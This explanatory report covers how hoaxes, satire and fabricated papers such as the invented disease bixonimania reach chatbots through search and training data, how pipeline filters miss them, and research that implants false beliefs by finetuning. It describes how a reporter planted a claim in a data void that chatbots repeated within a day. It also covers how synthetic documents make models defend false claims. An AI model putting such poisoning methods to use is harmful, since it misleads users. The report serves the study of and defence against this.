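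According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers share work before peer review. The papers' lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, does not exist, and the name translates roughly as "lying loser".

The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), reports that a program detected the disease with 92% accuracy, and calls this result impressive "as this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab aboard the USS Enterprise. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial with "fifty made-up individuals". Its funders include a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*.

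A specialist could also find mistakes without getting the jokes. Both papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly the range from green to red. The second paper mentions skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs only from I to VI. Its abstract describes 50 participants split between two groups, but a table lists 50 in each. In the same table, the exposed group already rated their eyelids much pinker at the start of the trial (7 out of 10, compared with 4 in the other group).

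The papers' admissions that they were made up come after the abstracts, not at the start as NDTV reported. A search tool may give the model only an abstract or a few passages. For a model that received only the first paper's abstract, the wrong wavelengths would have been almost the only sign of a hoax.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT describe the condition as real |
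| 26 April 2024 | First preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A journal article mentions bixonimania as an emerging condition |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. According to Smithsonian magazine, some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

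When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out and mentioned that she spent a lot of time in front of a screen and was thinking about blue-light glasses. The chatbots then suggested other conditions, such as hyperpigmentation, and eventually bixonimania. The American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) uses the case to warn that relying on Gemini for health advice could be fatal. The case is weak evidence for that, because the invented disease is mild and came up only after more likely explanations.

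The hoax also got into a journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied dark circles under the eyes in 250 patients at an Indian hospital. When discussing screen time, they described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cited a source for it. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article 16 months later because it contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and the editors had lost confidence in the work (*Retraction*, 2026). The authors disagreed with the decision.

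Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal had now mentioned it. That is plausible, but nobody compared chatbots' answers from just before and just after the article appeared.

For almost two years, the only warnings on either preprint were the ones its authors had planted. Both preprints are now gone from the server, and the withdrawal notice for the second says its content was fabricated.

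### What the case can show

An answer given before 26 April 2024 can't have come from either preprint, so it must have come from the blog posts or the question itself. Even an answer from the last days of April can't have come from the second preprint or the journal article. News stories that attribute the April answers to the fake papers may therefore overstate the papers' role.

The dates also point to retrieval rather than training. Osmanovic Thunström explains the result mainly through Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. But at most 45 days passed between the first blog post and the end of April. In that time, a developer would have had to collect the post, prepare the data, train a model on it and release the model. It is much more likely that the chatbots found the posts through a search. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine,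 and Osmanovic Thunström herself says that the blogs were picked up immediately. Later answers are harder to interpret, because by 2025 the posts and papers could also have been in training data. (Whether such text changes a model for good is a question for controlled training experiments.)

Chatbots might have given some of these answers even without the hoax, because they sometimes explain things that nobody has written about. In Tom's Guide's *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots*, a reporter asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to define "I've got ketchup in my pocket and mustard up my sleeve". Only one identified the idiom as fake, and another made up a cultural history for it. In the laboratory tests with planted medical terms, models also elaborated on the invented detail in at least half the cases.

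Copilot's answer could be an error of this kind. "Intriguing and relatively rare" would fit almost any invented disease, and the chatbot may just have been agreeing with the user. Gemini's answer is better evidence of copying from the hoax, because nobody could guess from the name that blue light was the cause, though it would be weaker if the user had already mentioned blue light. The most useful answers repeat an arbitrary detail, such as the first preprint's claim that the disease affects 1 in 90,000 people. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave prevalence rates for bixonimania. If it gave that number, it almost certainly got it from the hoax.

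The team could have settled much of this by inventing a second disease as a control, publishing nothing about it, and asking the same questions about both. Suppose a chatbot treated bixonimania as real in 60% of its answers and the unpublished disease as real in 40%. The hoax pages would account for only 20 percentage points, and the rest would come from the chatbot's general tendency to explain whatever it is asked about. The team could also have asked about bixonimania before publishing the first post, repeated each question many times, and recorded which pages the chatbots fetched.

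In this case, several popular chatbots described an invented disease as real, and retrieval is the most likely explanation for at least some of their answers. The case doesn't show how often this happens.

### Answers after the hoax became known

The chatbots' answers became more sceptical over time, but not consistently. On 11 March 2026 ChatGPT called bixonimania "made-up", though it still sometimes described it as a "proposed subtype", according to Gadget Review. Copilot called it "not widely recognized", which is still misleading because the disease doesn't exist. These answers came before *Nature*'s report. Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease* says several chatbots have changed since the study and some now express suspicion. NDTV also reports that chatbots changed their answers after Osmanovic Thunström made the experiment public.

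Google responded that it was open about generative AI's limitations and that Gemini advises users to consult professionals. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's current models are much better at giving safe and accurate medical information. In these replies, neither company explained why the chatbots accepted the hoax.

A correct answer about bixonimania is now weak evidence that a chatbot would catch the next hoax. The disease has a Wikipedia article, and many news stories explain that it is fake. A chatbot that searches for the name will find those pages, so the same model could give a wrong answer in 2024 and a right one in 2026 without getting any better at judging sources. A fair test of improvement would need a new hoax that no one had exposed yet.

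### How copying removes the label

Ben Black runs Cwmbran Life, a news site for the Welsh town of Cwmbran, and used to publish a joke story every April Fools' Day. In 2020 he wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised the town for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He made up the number and a quote from a resident. That afternoon he marked the story as a prank, but the next day he found that a national news site had picked it up without his permission. He tried to have that version removed, but it is still online.

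The BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* reports that Black had forgotten about the story until 1 April 2025, when he searched for his old pranks. In Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above the ordinary search results, he read that Cwmbran reportedly had the highest concentration of roundabouts in the world. Just below it was an article from a learner-driver website that also repeated the claim. Google said it was looking into the matter.

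"Reportedly" is a slight hedge, but it doesn't make clear that the report was a joke. It isn't clear which page the AI Overview relied on. Black's own page had a label, which the Overview left out if that page was its source. The other pages may not have had one, because a correction to the original doesn't change the copies.

The chance of missing the label grows with the number of copies. Suppose there is one labelled original and $k$ unlabelled copies, and a search tool fetches $m$ of these pages at random. The chance that it fetches the labelled one is

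$$P(\text{label seen}) = \frac{m}{k+1} \quad \text{for } m \le k+1$$

If the tool fetches three pages, it is certain to retrieve the label when there are two copies, but has only a 30% chance when there are nine. Real search engines don't choose pages at random, and they may well rank a large news site above a small local one, which would make the tool more likely to miss the label. The copies also look like independent confirmation. A model that finds the same claim on a news site and a driving site can't easily trace both back to one man's joke.

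Satire can lose its label in scientific publishing too. In August 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a case report about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that research sleuths believed its images came from a 2015 satirical paper about a condition of the same name. Anyone who reads only the later report has no reason to suspect a joke. The *Cureus* article had a similar effect because it repeated the claim about bixonimania without mentioning Starfleet Academy or the made-up participants.

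### Questions that only a joke answers

In May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States, people began sharing screenshots of strange answers. When asked how many rocks a person should eat, one AI Overview drew on a 2021 Onion story to recommend at least one small rock a day, and attributed the advice to geologists.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in the blog post *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024) that practically nobody had asked this question before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any web pages discuss it seriously. A geological software company had republished the Onion story on its website, and the AI Overview linked to that page. Readers of the copy no longer saw the joke on The Onion's site, so it too had lost a sign that it was satire.

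Reid called the lack of serious pages a "data void". A search engine looks for pages that match the question, and the Onion story matches it almost perfectly. Books and websites on nutrition don't usually say how many rocks to eat, because nobody needs to be told. The better a search engine is at finding pages on the exact subject, the more reliably it will find the joke. If the model is instructed to base its answer on the pages it receives, it has little else to use.

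Bixonimania is an extreme case because at first every page that mentioned the name came from the hoaxers. A false claim about conjunctivitis would have had to compete with thousands of medical pages. An invented name avoids that competition, but few people will search for it. This may be why describing the symptoms led to bixonimania so slowly, while asking about it by name worked at once.

Google said it had made its systems better at recognising nonsensical questions that should not get an AI Overview. It also limited the use of satire and humour, and of user-generated content where it could lead to misleading advice. The Cwmbran answer appeared about ten months after these changes. A filter that recognises The Onion would not catch an April Fools' story on a site that publishes real news the rest of the year, let alone a copy on a driving site. A check for nonsensical questions would not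 help either, because a question about roundabouts in Wales is sensible.

### A hoax about hot dogs

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, showed in February 2026 how easily someone can exploit a data void. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI – and it only took 20 minutes*, he describes writing an article on his personal website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating his ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not.

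This is clearer evidence of retrieval than the bixonimania answers are. No company trains and releases a model in a day, and a chatbot would be very unlikely to guess that Germain had won a hot dog contest. But the test was informal and covered only one claim, on a subject where he knew there would be no competing pages.

Some answers included a note that the article might be a joke. Germain added a statement that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. If that is what changed their answers, the models were relying on the label without being able to tell whether it was honest. A rule to trust such labels would work for The Onion, whose writers want readers to get the joke, but not for writers who want to deceive.

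Google replied that the ranking systems behind its AI search keep results 99% free of spam. That figure describes search results in general, and a data void can be almost entirely spam without much effect on the average. OpenAI said that it takes steps to disrupt covert attempts to influence its tools.

### Error rates across many questions

Stories like these can't show how common the problem is, because people share the answers that go wrong. Reid wrote in 2024 that Google's AI Overviews broke the company's content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. But an answer can be false without breaking a policy, and the roundabout story probably would not have counted as a violation.

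NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests chatbots with questions about false claims that are already circulating. Most of these claims are attempts to deceive, so the results are more relevant to hoaxes than to satire. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* compares August 2024 with August 2025, and The Decoder gives the averages for the ten leading chatbots. The last row below is calculated from the other two.

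| Response to a question about a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Other answers, mainly corrections | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the increase to web search. Chatbots that had once declined to answer because their training data was too old now searched online, and sometimes found an answer on an unreliable site. This is probably only part of the explanation. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the questions and repeated the falsehood in 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered every question at that level of accuracy, the share of questions that drew a false answer would have risen from 18% to 26%. The rest of the increase, about nine points, came from less accurate answers or harder questions. Corrections also became more common, which is missing from the headline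 about false information.

In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published an analysis of how chatbots answered questions about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave false answers, both before and after Full Fact wrote about the claims. A data void can't fully explain the later errors, because an accurate page on the exact subject already existed. Perhaps the search tools did not fetch it, or the models gave more weight to other pages.

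*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a more encouraging test from the same month, with questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and they passed on falsehoods uncritically less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. These results don't prove that chatbots have improved since NewsGuard's 2025 audit, because the questions were different. Also, there are usually fact checks of well-known propaganda for a chatbot to find, but not of a new hoax or an obscure April Fools' joke.

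## How does such text get into training data, and do filters remove it?

Pages that fool a search tool can also end up in the training data of later models. Developers filter out most of what a crawler collects, but the filters mainly look for spam, duplicates and poor writing. Nobody seems to have tracked what a real pipeline does with an Onion article, a parody paper like the two on bixonimania, or a readable cancer paper with invented data. The predictions here about such texts are therefore based on how each step works.

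### Collecting the pages

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 snapshots from the Common Crawl archive, which gave them 252.6 billion documents to filter.

A crawler can collect all three texts if they are free to read. Even general web collections contain many research papers. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists the publishers PLOS, Frontiers and Springer among the 25 largest sources of text in C4, an older collection drawn from Common Crawl.

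A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and reputable sites do this far more often than unreliable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones barred at least one AI crawler. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, but under 5% of the misinformation sites did. If crawlers obey these requests, the number of misinformation sites per reputable site in a new crawl would rise by roughly 60% to 100%.

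The effect on training data has been smaller so far. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found that, as of January 2025, opt-outs had hardly changed the mix of text. One likely reason is that developers still use snapshots from before most sites opted out. Publishers are now also trying to get their pages removed from Common Crawl's archive, and Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 of them, including CNN and NBC, have opted out.

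### Cleaning the text

The next step, text extraction, keeps all three texts but can remove the clues that they are false. A page can lose its date along with its menus and footers. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *CORTEX* that existing pipelines do not keep structured metadata such as the publication date, so an April Fools' story may lose its "1 April" unless the date is also in the body of the article.

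Some pipelines remove more text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses a classifier to remove "non-narrative content" line by line, and Gan and colleagues drop sentences that score badly. Either method might discard a line such as "This story is satire", though this is a guess.

Language and rule filters then remove pages that are in the wrong language, repeat themselves or contain common spam phrases. An Onion article passes easily because it is ordinary English prose. A fabricated paper does too, and even a SCIgen paper probably would, since its sentences are grammatical. Some developers also remove text to which a simple language model assigns a low probability, but Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) warn in *propella-1* that "fluent nonsense scores well" on this test.

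Developers can also block whole websites. The blocklist in *CuraWeb* (2026) targets spam and adult sites. *CRED-1* (2026) lists 2,672 low-credibility domains, drawn partly from a source that tags satire. Developers could use that list as a filter, but it would miss articles copied to other sites, such as the Onion story about eating rocks that a geological software company republished.

### Removing duplicates

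Removing exact duplicates cut CuraWeb's collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, keeping about one in 4.5. Many of the duplicates were presumably the same page collected again in a later snapshot. Deduplication limits the influence of a hoax that spreads by exact copying. This is useful because Krestnikov's small models favored a false rule more strongly the more often it appeared in their training data. But it doesn't remove articles that retell the hoax in different words.

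Deduplication can also remove the wrong copy. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of duplicates. If a site adds a correction to an article and the crawler returns, this rule favours the corrected version. But the cluster may also contain a near-identical, unlabelled copy from another site, as could have happened with the story about Cwmbran's roundabouts. If the crawler visited that copy last, the pipeline would keep it and delete the labelled original.

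### What a quality classifier learns

The developer then scores the remaining pages with a small model called a quality classifier and discards those below a cutoff. The scores depend on the examples used to train the classifier, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a page is accurate.

The filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. It computes

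$$P(\text{high quality} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j n_j(x))}}$$

where $n_j(x)$ measures how often word or word pair $j$ occurs in page $x$, and training sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$. Nothing in the formula represents whether a sentence is true. "Drinking seawater cures dehydration" and "drinking seawater worsens dehydration" differ only in the terms that contain the verb, so in a long article the choice of verb would hardly affect the score.

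Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). If the test used all the articles, this p-value means that the two distributions were never more than about 1.9 percentage points apart:

$$\max_s |F_{\text{reliable}}(s) - F_{\text{unreliable}}(s)| \approx 0.019$$

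Here $F(s)$ is the share of articles that score $s$ or less. So the filter would have kept nearly the same share of both groups at any cutoff. The ratings apply to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish true stories, but a filter sensitive to accuracy should still have shown a larger gap.

Subject and style mattered much more. Among opinion pieces from school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher (out of 100) than those about food, other things being equal. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. An Onion story about a president, written like a news report, could therefore score well.

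### Educational filters

Many newer filters select pages for educational value instead. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection, a large language model scored sample pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model learned to predict those scores. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the scoring instructions, which cover a page's relevance to school subjects, coherence, clarity and suitability for teaching children, but not whether it is true.

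Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also tested how much style affects the score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep all the facts and add none. Average scores rose for all three classifiers, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier's average went from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages moved from a score of 2 or below to the usual cutoff of 3. The score for one person's account of a very good cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76. The rewriting almost certainly didn't make the pages more accurate, and it may have introduced some mistakes.

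The small classifier is only part of the problem. The large model also scored pages higher than people did, by an average of 0.77 points when both applied the same instructions to 100 pages. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary pages.

An educational filter would probably remove many Onion articles because of their subject and tone, not because they are false. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) compares the original and filtered collections by the perplexity of models trained on them. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower perplexity on a kind of text means the model predicts it better.

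| Text to predict | Perplexity, original collection | Perplexity, educational filter |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Wikipedia on mass media | 14.4 | 18.1 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |

Training on the filtered collection prepared models better for scientific papers and worse for Reddit posts. Such a filter should favour a fabricated paper over an Onion article, although the scoring instructions reserve the highest scores for material a schoolchild could follow. A news story that explains the fabricated finding in simple terms might therefore score higher than the paper.

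A parody paper might pass FineWeb-Edu's classifier because the underlying model can process only 512 tokens, or roughly a page of text. In the bixonimania papers, the admission that they are made up comes only after the abstract, so the classifier could score such a paper without processing the clearest sign that it is a parody.

### Filters that consider accuracy

No published study seems to have repeated the comparison of reliable and unreliable news with a filter from 2025 or 2026, but we know what some of these filters are designed to measure. Idahl and colleagues label more than three billion documents with 18 properties, including writing quality, depth of reasoning and commercial bias, but none of the properties is truth. Gan and colleagues compare earlier pipelines and conclude that those for C4 and DCLM do not address factual accuracy, while those for FineWeb and Nemotron-CC capture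 it only partly.

Their own system asks large language models to consider accuracy, but as one part of a combined score that also covers reasoning, expression and harmful content. Good writing could therefore offset a false page's errors. A model with only 0.3 billion parameters then learns to predict that score. It cannot store many facts, so it probably relies largely on wording that tends to accompany a low score.

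*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of 24 trillion tokens, has a separate label for technical correctness. Agreement between annotators on this label is about 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for the type of document. Correctness is evidently harder to judge, and annotators who share a mistaken belief would still agree. The pipeline in *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) used these labels to select text partly for correctness, so filtering on something closer to truth is feasible. Such filtering may still miss fabricated papers, because a plausible fabrication may contain no visible error.

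Filtering training data with quality classifiers improves models. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes this to removing bad text rather than to the remaining text being closer to the classifier's examples of good text. A well-written fabricated paper is not the kind of text such a filter removes.

In the last step, called mixing, developers decide how much text to take from each source. Olmo 3's mix includes scientific PDFs as well as web pages, so a fabricated paper can enter as a PDF even if the web filters reject it. Some developers also use quality scores to order the training text, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz mention, so a high score can affect when a page is used as well as whether it is included.

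### How much gets through

Researchers have counted retracted papers and some officially corrected errors in open collections, but apparently no one has counted satire or hoaxes. The counts below come from Gracia, who believes his count of retracted papers is the first for a named training collection.

| Material | Collection | Amount found |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers | peS2o | About 12,200 of 38,422 searched (32%) |
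| Retracted papers in health and biology | peS2o | About 8,800 of 18,553 (48%) |
| Corrected errors in EU laws | FineWeb-2, French and Italian | About 120 of 1,764 (7%) |
| Corrected errors in internet standards | A sample of FineWeb | At least 60 of 2,321 (2.6%) |
| Satire | C4, FineWeb or Olmo 3 | No published count |
| Hoax pages and nonsense papers | C4, FineWeb or Olmo 3 | No published count |

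Most of the retracted papers are not fabrications. Applying the shares in the retraction notices to the total gives roughly 850 papers whose notices cite falsified or fabricated data, and 2,700 that cite paper mills or manipulated peer review. The number of fabricated papers that journals have not caught is unknown.

The legal and technical errors are honest mistakes, but they show how copies outlast corrections. Of the errors in EU laws that Gracia found on the web, 91% were on sites outside the EU's own. For only two of the 60 errors in internet standards did he find the corrected text on a page collected after someone had reported the error. (An AI model did most of the checking in this study, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools.)

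*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl*, by Hagar and Bandy, provides the web addresses of the pages in C4 and two other collections. A researcher could get a first count of satire fairly easily by matching these addresses against a list of satirical sites. This count would be a minimum, since it would miss jokes on ordinary sites and satire copied to other sites.

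### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A meaningless phrase may have entered a model's training data through a document-scanning error. In November 2022 a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym pointed out the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a published paper. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, but there is no vegetative kind.

Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* gives a possible origin for "vegetative electron microscopy", suggested by the software engineer Alexander Magazinov. A 1959 article was printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in the left column opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

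Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the scanning error to two papers from the 1950s and found a second possible source. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so the English phrase in papers by Iranian researchers from 2017 and 2019 could have come from a mistranslation, independent of the old scans.

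By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. Springer Nature had retracted the one the chemist spotted, citing problems that included compromised peer review and nonstandard phrases. That paper's title matched a Telegram advertisement selling authorship. MDPI corrected the phrase in another paper to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the wording in a third paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

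Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology then tested language models for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them passages from the original papers and checking how each model continued the text. GPT-3 consistently produced it, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In an example from a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that GPT-3 most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl.

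That is plausible, but the models differ in other ways. According to Gururangan and colleagues, BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, and GPT-2 from web pages popular on Reddit. GPT-3 added Common Crawl, but it also had a larger set of those web pages and another collection of books. It was over 100 times as large as GPT-2, so it could memorise more rare phrases. A stronger test would search for the phrase in the published training data of an open model. To establish the cause, researchers would still have to train a comparable model without the pages that contain it.

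The test also does not show that chatbots put the phrase into the scientific papers. The phrase appeared in print in 2017, before GPT-3 existed, and later authors could have copied it from earlier papers or repeated the same mistranslation. A model that continues a passage with the phrase may only be reproducing text it has seen, and its answer to a direct question might still be that no such technique exists.

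### The cost of filtering by keyword

Snoswell and colleagues point out that deleting every page that contains "vegetative electron microscopy" from training data would also remove their own article, which explains that the phrase is nonsense. It would remove Retraction Watch's report too.

Such a filter can leave the remaining text more misleading. Suppose 20 pages use the phrase as if it were real and 20 others explain the mistake. The filter removes all 20 explanations, because they quote the phrase exactly, but only 18 of the pages that use it as real, because a scanning error has changed a letter in the other two. The training data would then contain two pages with a garbled version of the error and none that correct it. Keyword filters also only work for errors that someone has already found, and many tortured phrases have innocent uses.

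Removing retracted papers is easier because a developer can look them up by their identifiers. OpenAlex, a public index of research, flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers that Gracia checked there. But what others wrote about a paper remains after the paper is deleted. Of those papers, 53% were cited in work published at least a year after the retraction. Of the 24 such citations that Gracia could confirm, none mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

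## Does a model trained on false documents come to believe them?

A false claim can pass every filter and still have little effect on the model, which may hardly learn it or may learn only its wording. Researchers test this by training a model on false documents and checking whether it treats the claim as true. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it asserts it, uses it in related tasks and defends it when challenged, whether or not the model has any inner experience.

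In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed an unusually thorough set of such tests. They wanted to know whether developers could deliberately change a model's beliefs for safety research, not how hoaxes affect models, so they looked for the training method that worked best. Their results therefore show what false documents can do under favourable conditions, rather than what they usually do.

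### Tests of belief

One of the false claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C). A model that repeats this when asked may have learned only the sentence, so the researchers also used less direct tests.

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct question | What temperature do professionals use for cakes? |
| Related task | Write the code for a smart oven |
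| Indirect consequence | Describe the temperature safety rules in a commercial bakery |
| Estimate several steps away | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and so on how hot they run |
| Criticism | Find what is false in a text that recommends 450°F |
| Debate | Respond to another model that argues against 450°F over four turns |

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

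They also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell from these numbers whether a statement is true:

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at the end of the statement. The researchers fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on 200 statements known to be true or false, then applied the probe to both versions of the cake claim. If the probe classifies 450°F as true and 350°F as false, the model represents the false claim much as it represents ordinary facts.

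A model can easily pass some of these tests without believing the false claim. If we tell it at the start of a conversation that cakes bake at 450°F, it may go along with this for the rest of the conversation. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a critique of earlier tests of this kind, argues that if such a prompt scores well on a measure, the measure is giving a false positive. Multiple-choice questions had this problem more than open-ended ones.

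### Training on 40,000 false documents

Slocum and colleagues tested a method called synthetic document finetuning on 24 false claims. For each claim, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model used this description to generate 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that all took the claim for granted. The researchers then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on a mixture of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, usually with one false claim at a time. The false documents averaged about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens per claim, and cost about $80 to generate.

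The researchers compared this with two methods that take less compute. One used the best of 20 prompts that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible. The other was direct model editing, which changes the internal numbers that link a subject to a fact about it, such as those linking cake baking to 350°F.

Direct editing did badly throughout. It often implanted only part of the story, and the model rarely used the claim in other tasks. Prompting did well on related tasks and estimates, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Only the models finetuned on documents both used the false claims widely and defended them, and how well they did so depended on the claim's plausibility.

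| Grade of claim | Example | Use in related tasks | Under challenge | Can a stricter probe identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious (9 claims) | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Weaker | Often gives way | Yes |
| Subtle (5) | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Strong | Mostly holds | Yes |
| Event before the training data ends (5) | In 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf | Strong | Mostly holds | Not for 3 of the 5 |
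| Event after the training data ends (5) | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Strong | Mostly holds | No |

The results for the last grade are weaker evidence about the effect of the training than they seem. The researchers had picked surprising real events and written false versions in which those events did not happen, so the original model often favoured the false version already.

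The gravity claim is an example of a brittle belief. Under Newton's law, the attraction between two objects falls with the square of the distance between them, $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$, but the false documents replaced the square with a cube. The finetuned model used the cube when solving physics problems, and the claim also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text containing the inverse-cube law, it could identify the law as false.

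The cake claim was also graded egregious (the full version recommends frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract). Yet in one example, Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, acknowledged that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F. Across six claims, letting this model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. It switched sides partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

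In debates, the finetuned models often tried to persuade their opponents of the false claims, citing details from the invented documents. Larger models held the false beliefs at least as strongly as smaller ones, in families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Greater capability did not protect the models tested, but the study did not include the much stronger models of 2026.

### Belief or role-play?

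A model trained on false documents might act as if they were true without believing them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this concern about implanted beliefs in general, and adds that a model may hold a belief in one context but not in another. The gravity model fits the second description well.

To test whether the finetuned models were role-playing, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true. They then put both kinds of model in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and for events before the end of the training data, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the finetuned models. This is good evidence that the finetuned models were not pretending.

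The evidence from probes is more complicated. The ordinary probe classified most claims, though not the most egregious, as true after finetuning, but it did much the same after prompting. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes to separate the true from the false, and tested each probe on a subject it had not been trained on. These probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events before it.

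The model may believe a claim even if the stricter probe catches it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected that difference. The test included true claims implanted in the same way to rule out such shortcuts, but this can't exclude all of them.

### Sober fabrications and absurd jokes

Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model assigned to a claim partly predicted whether training would instill it. For most of their measures, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility were less predictive.

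This suggests that a sober fabricated paper is more dangerous as training data than an absurd joke. Bohannon's invented cancer papers, in which a lichen molecule slows the growth of tumour cells, resemble the subtle claims. Bixonimania is more like an event after the training cutoff, because older text doesn't mention the name and so doesn't contradict it. The Onion's advice to eat a small rock every day conflicts with many things a model has already learned. But this is an inference, because the researchers did not train models on actual satire or fabricated papers.

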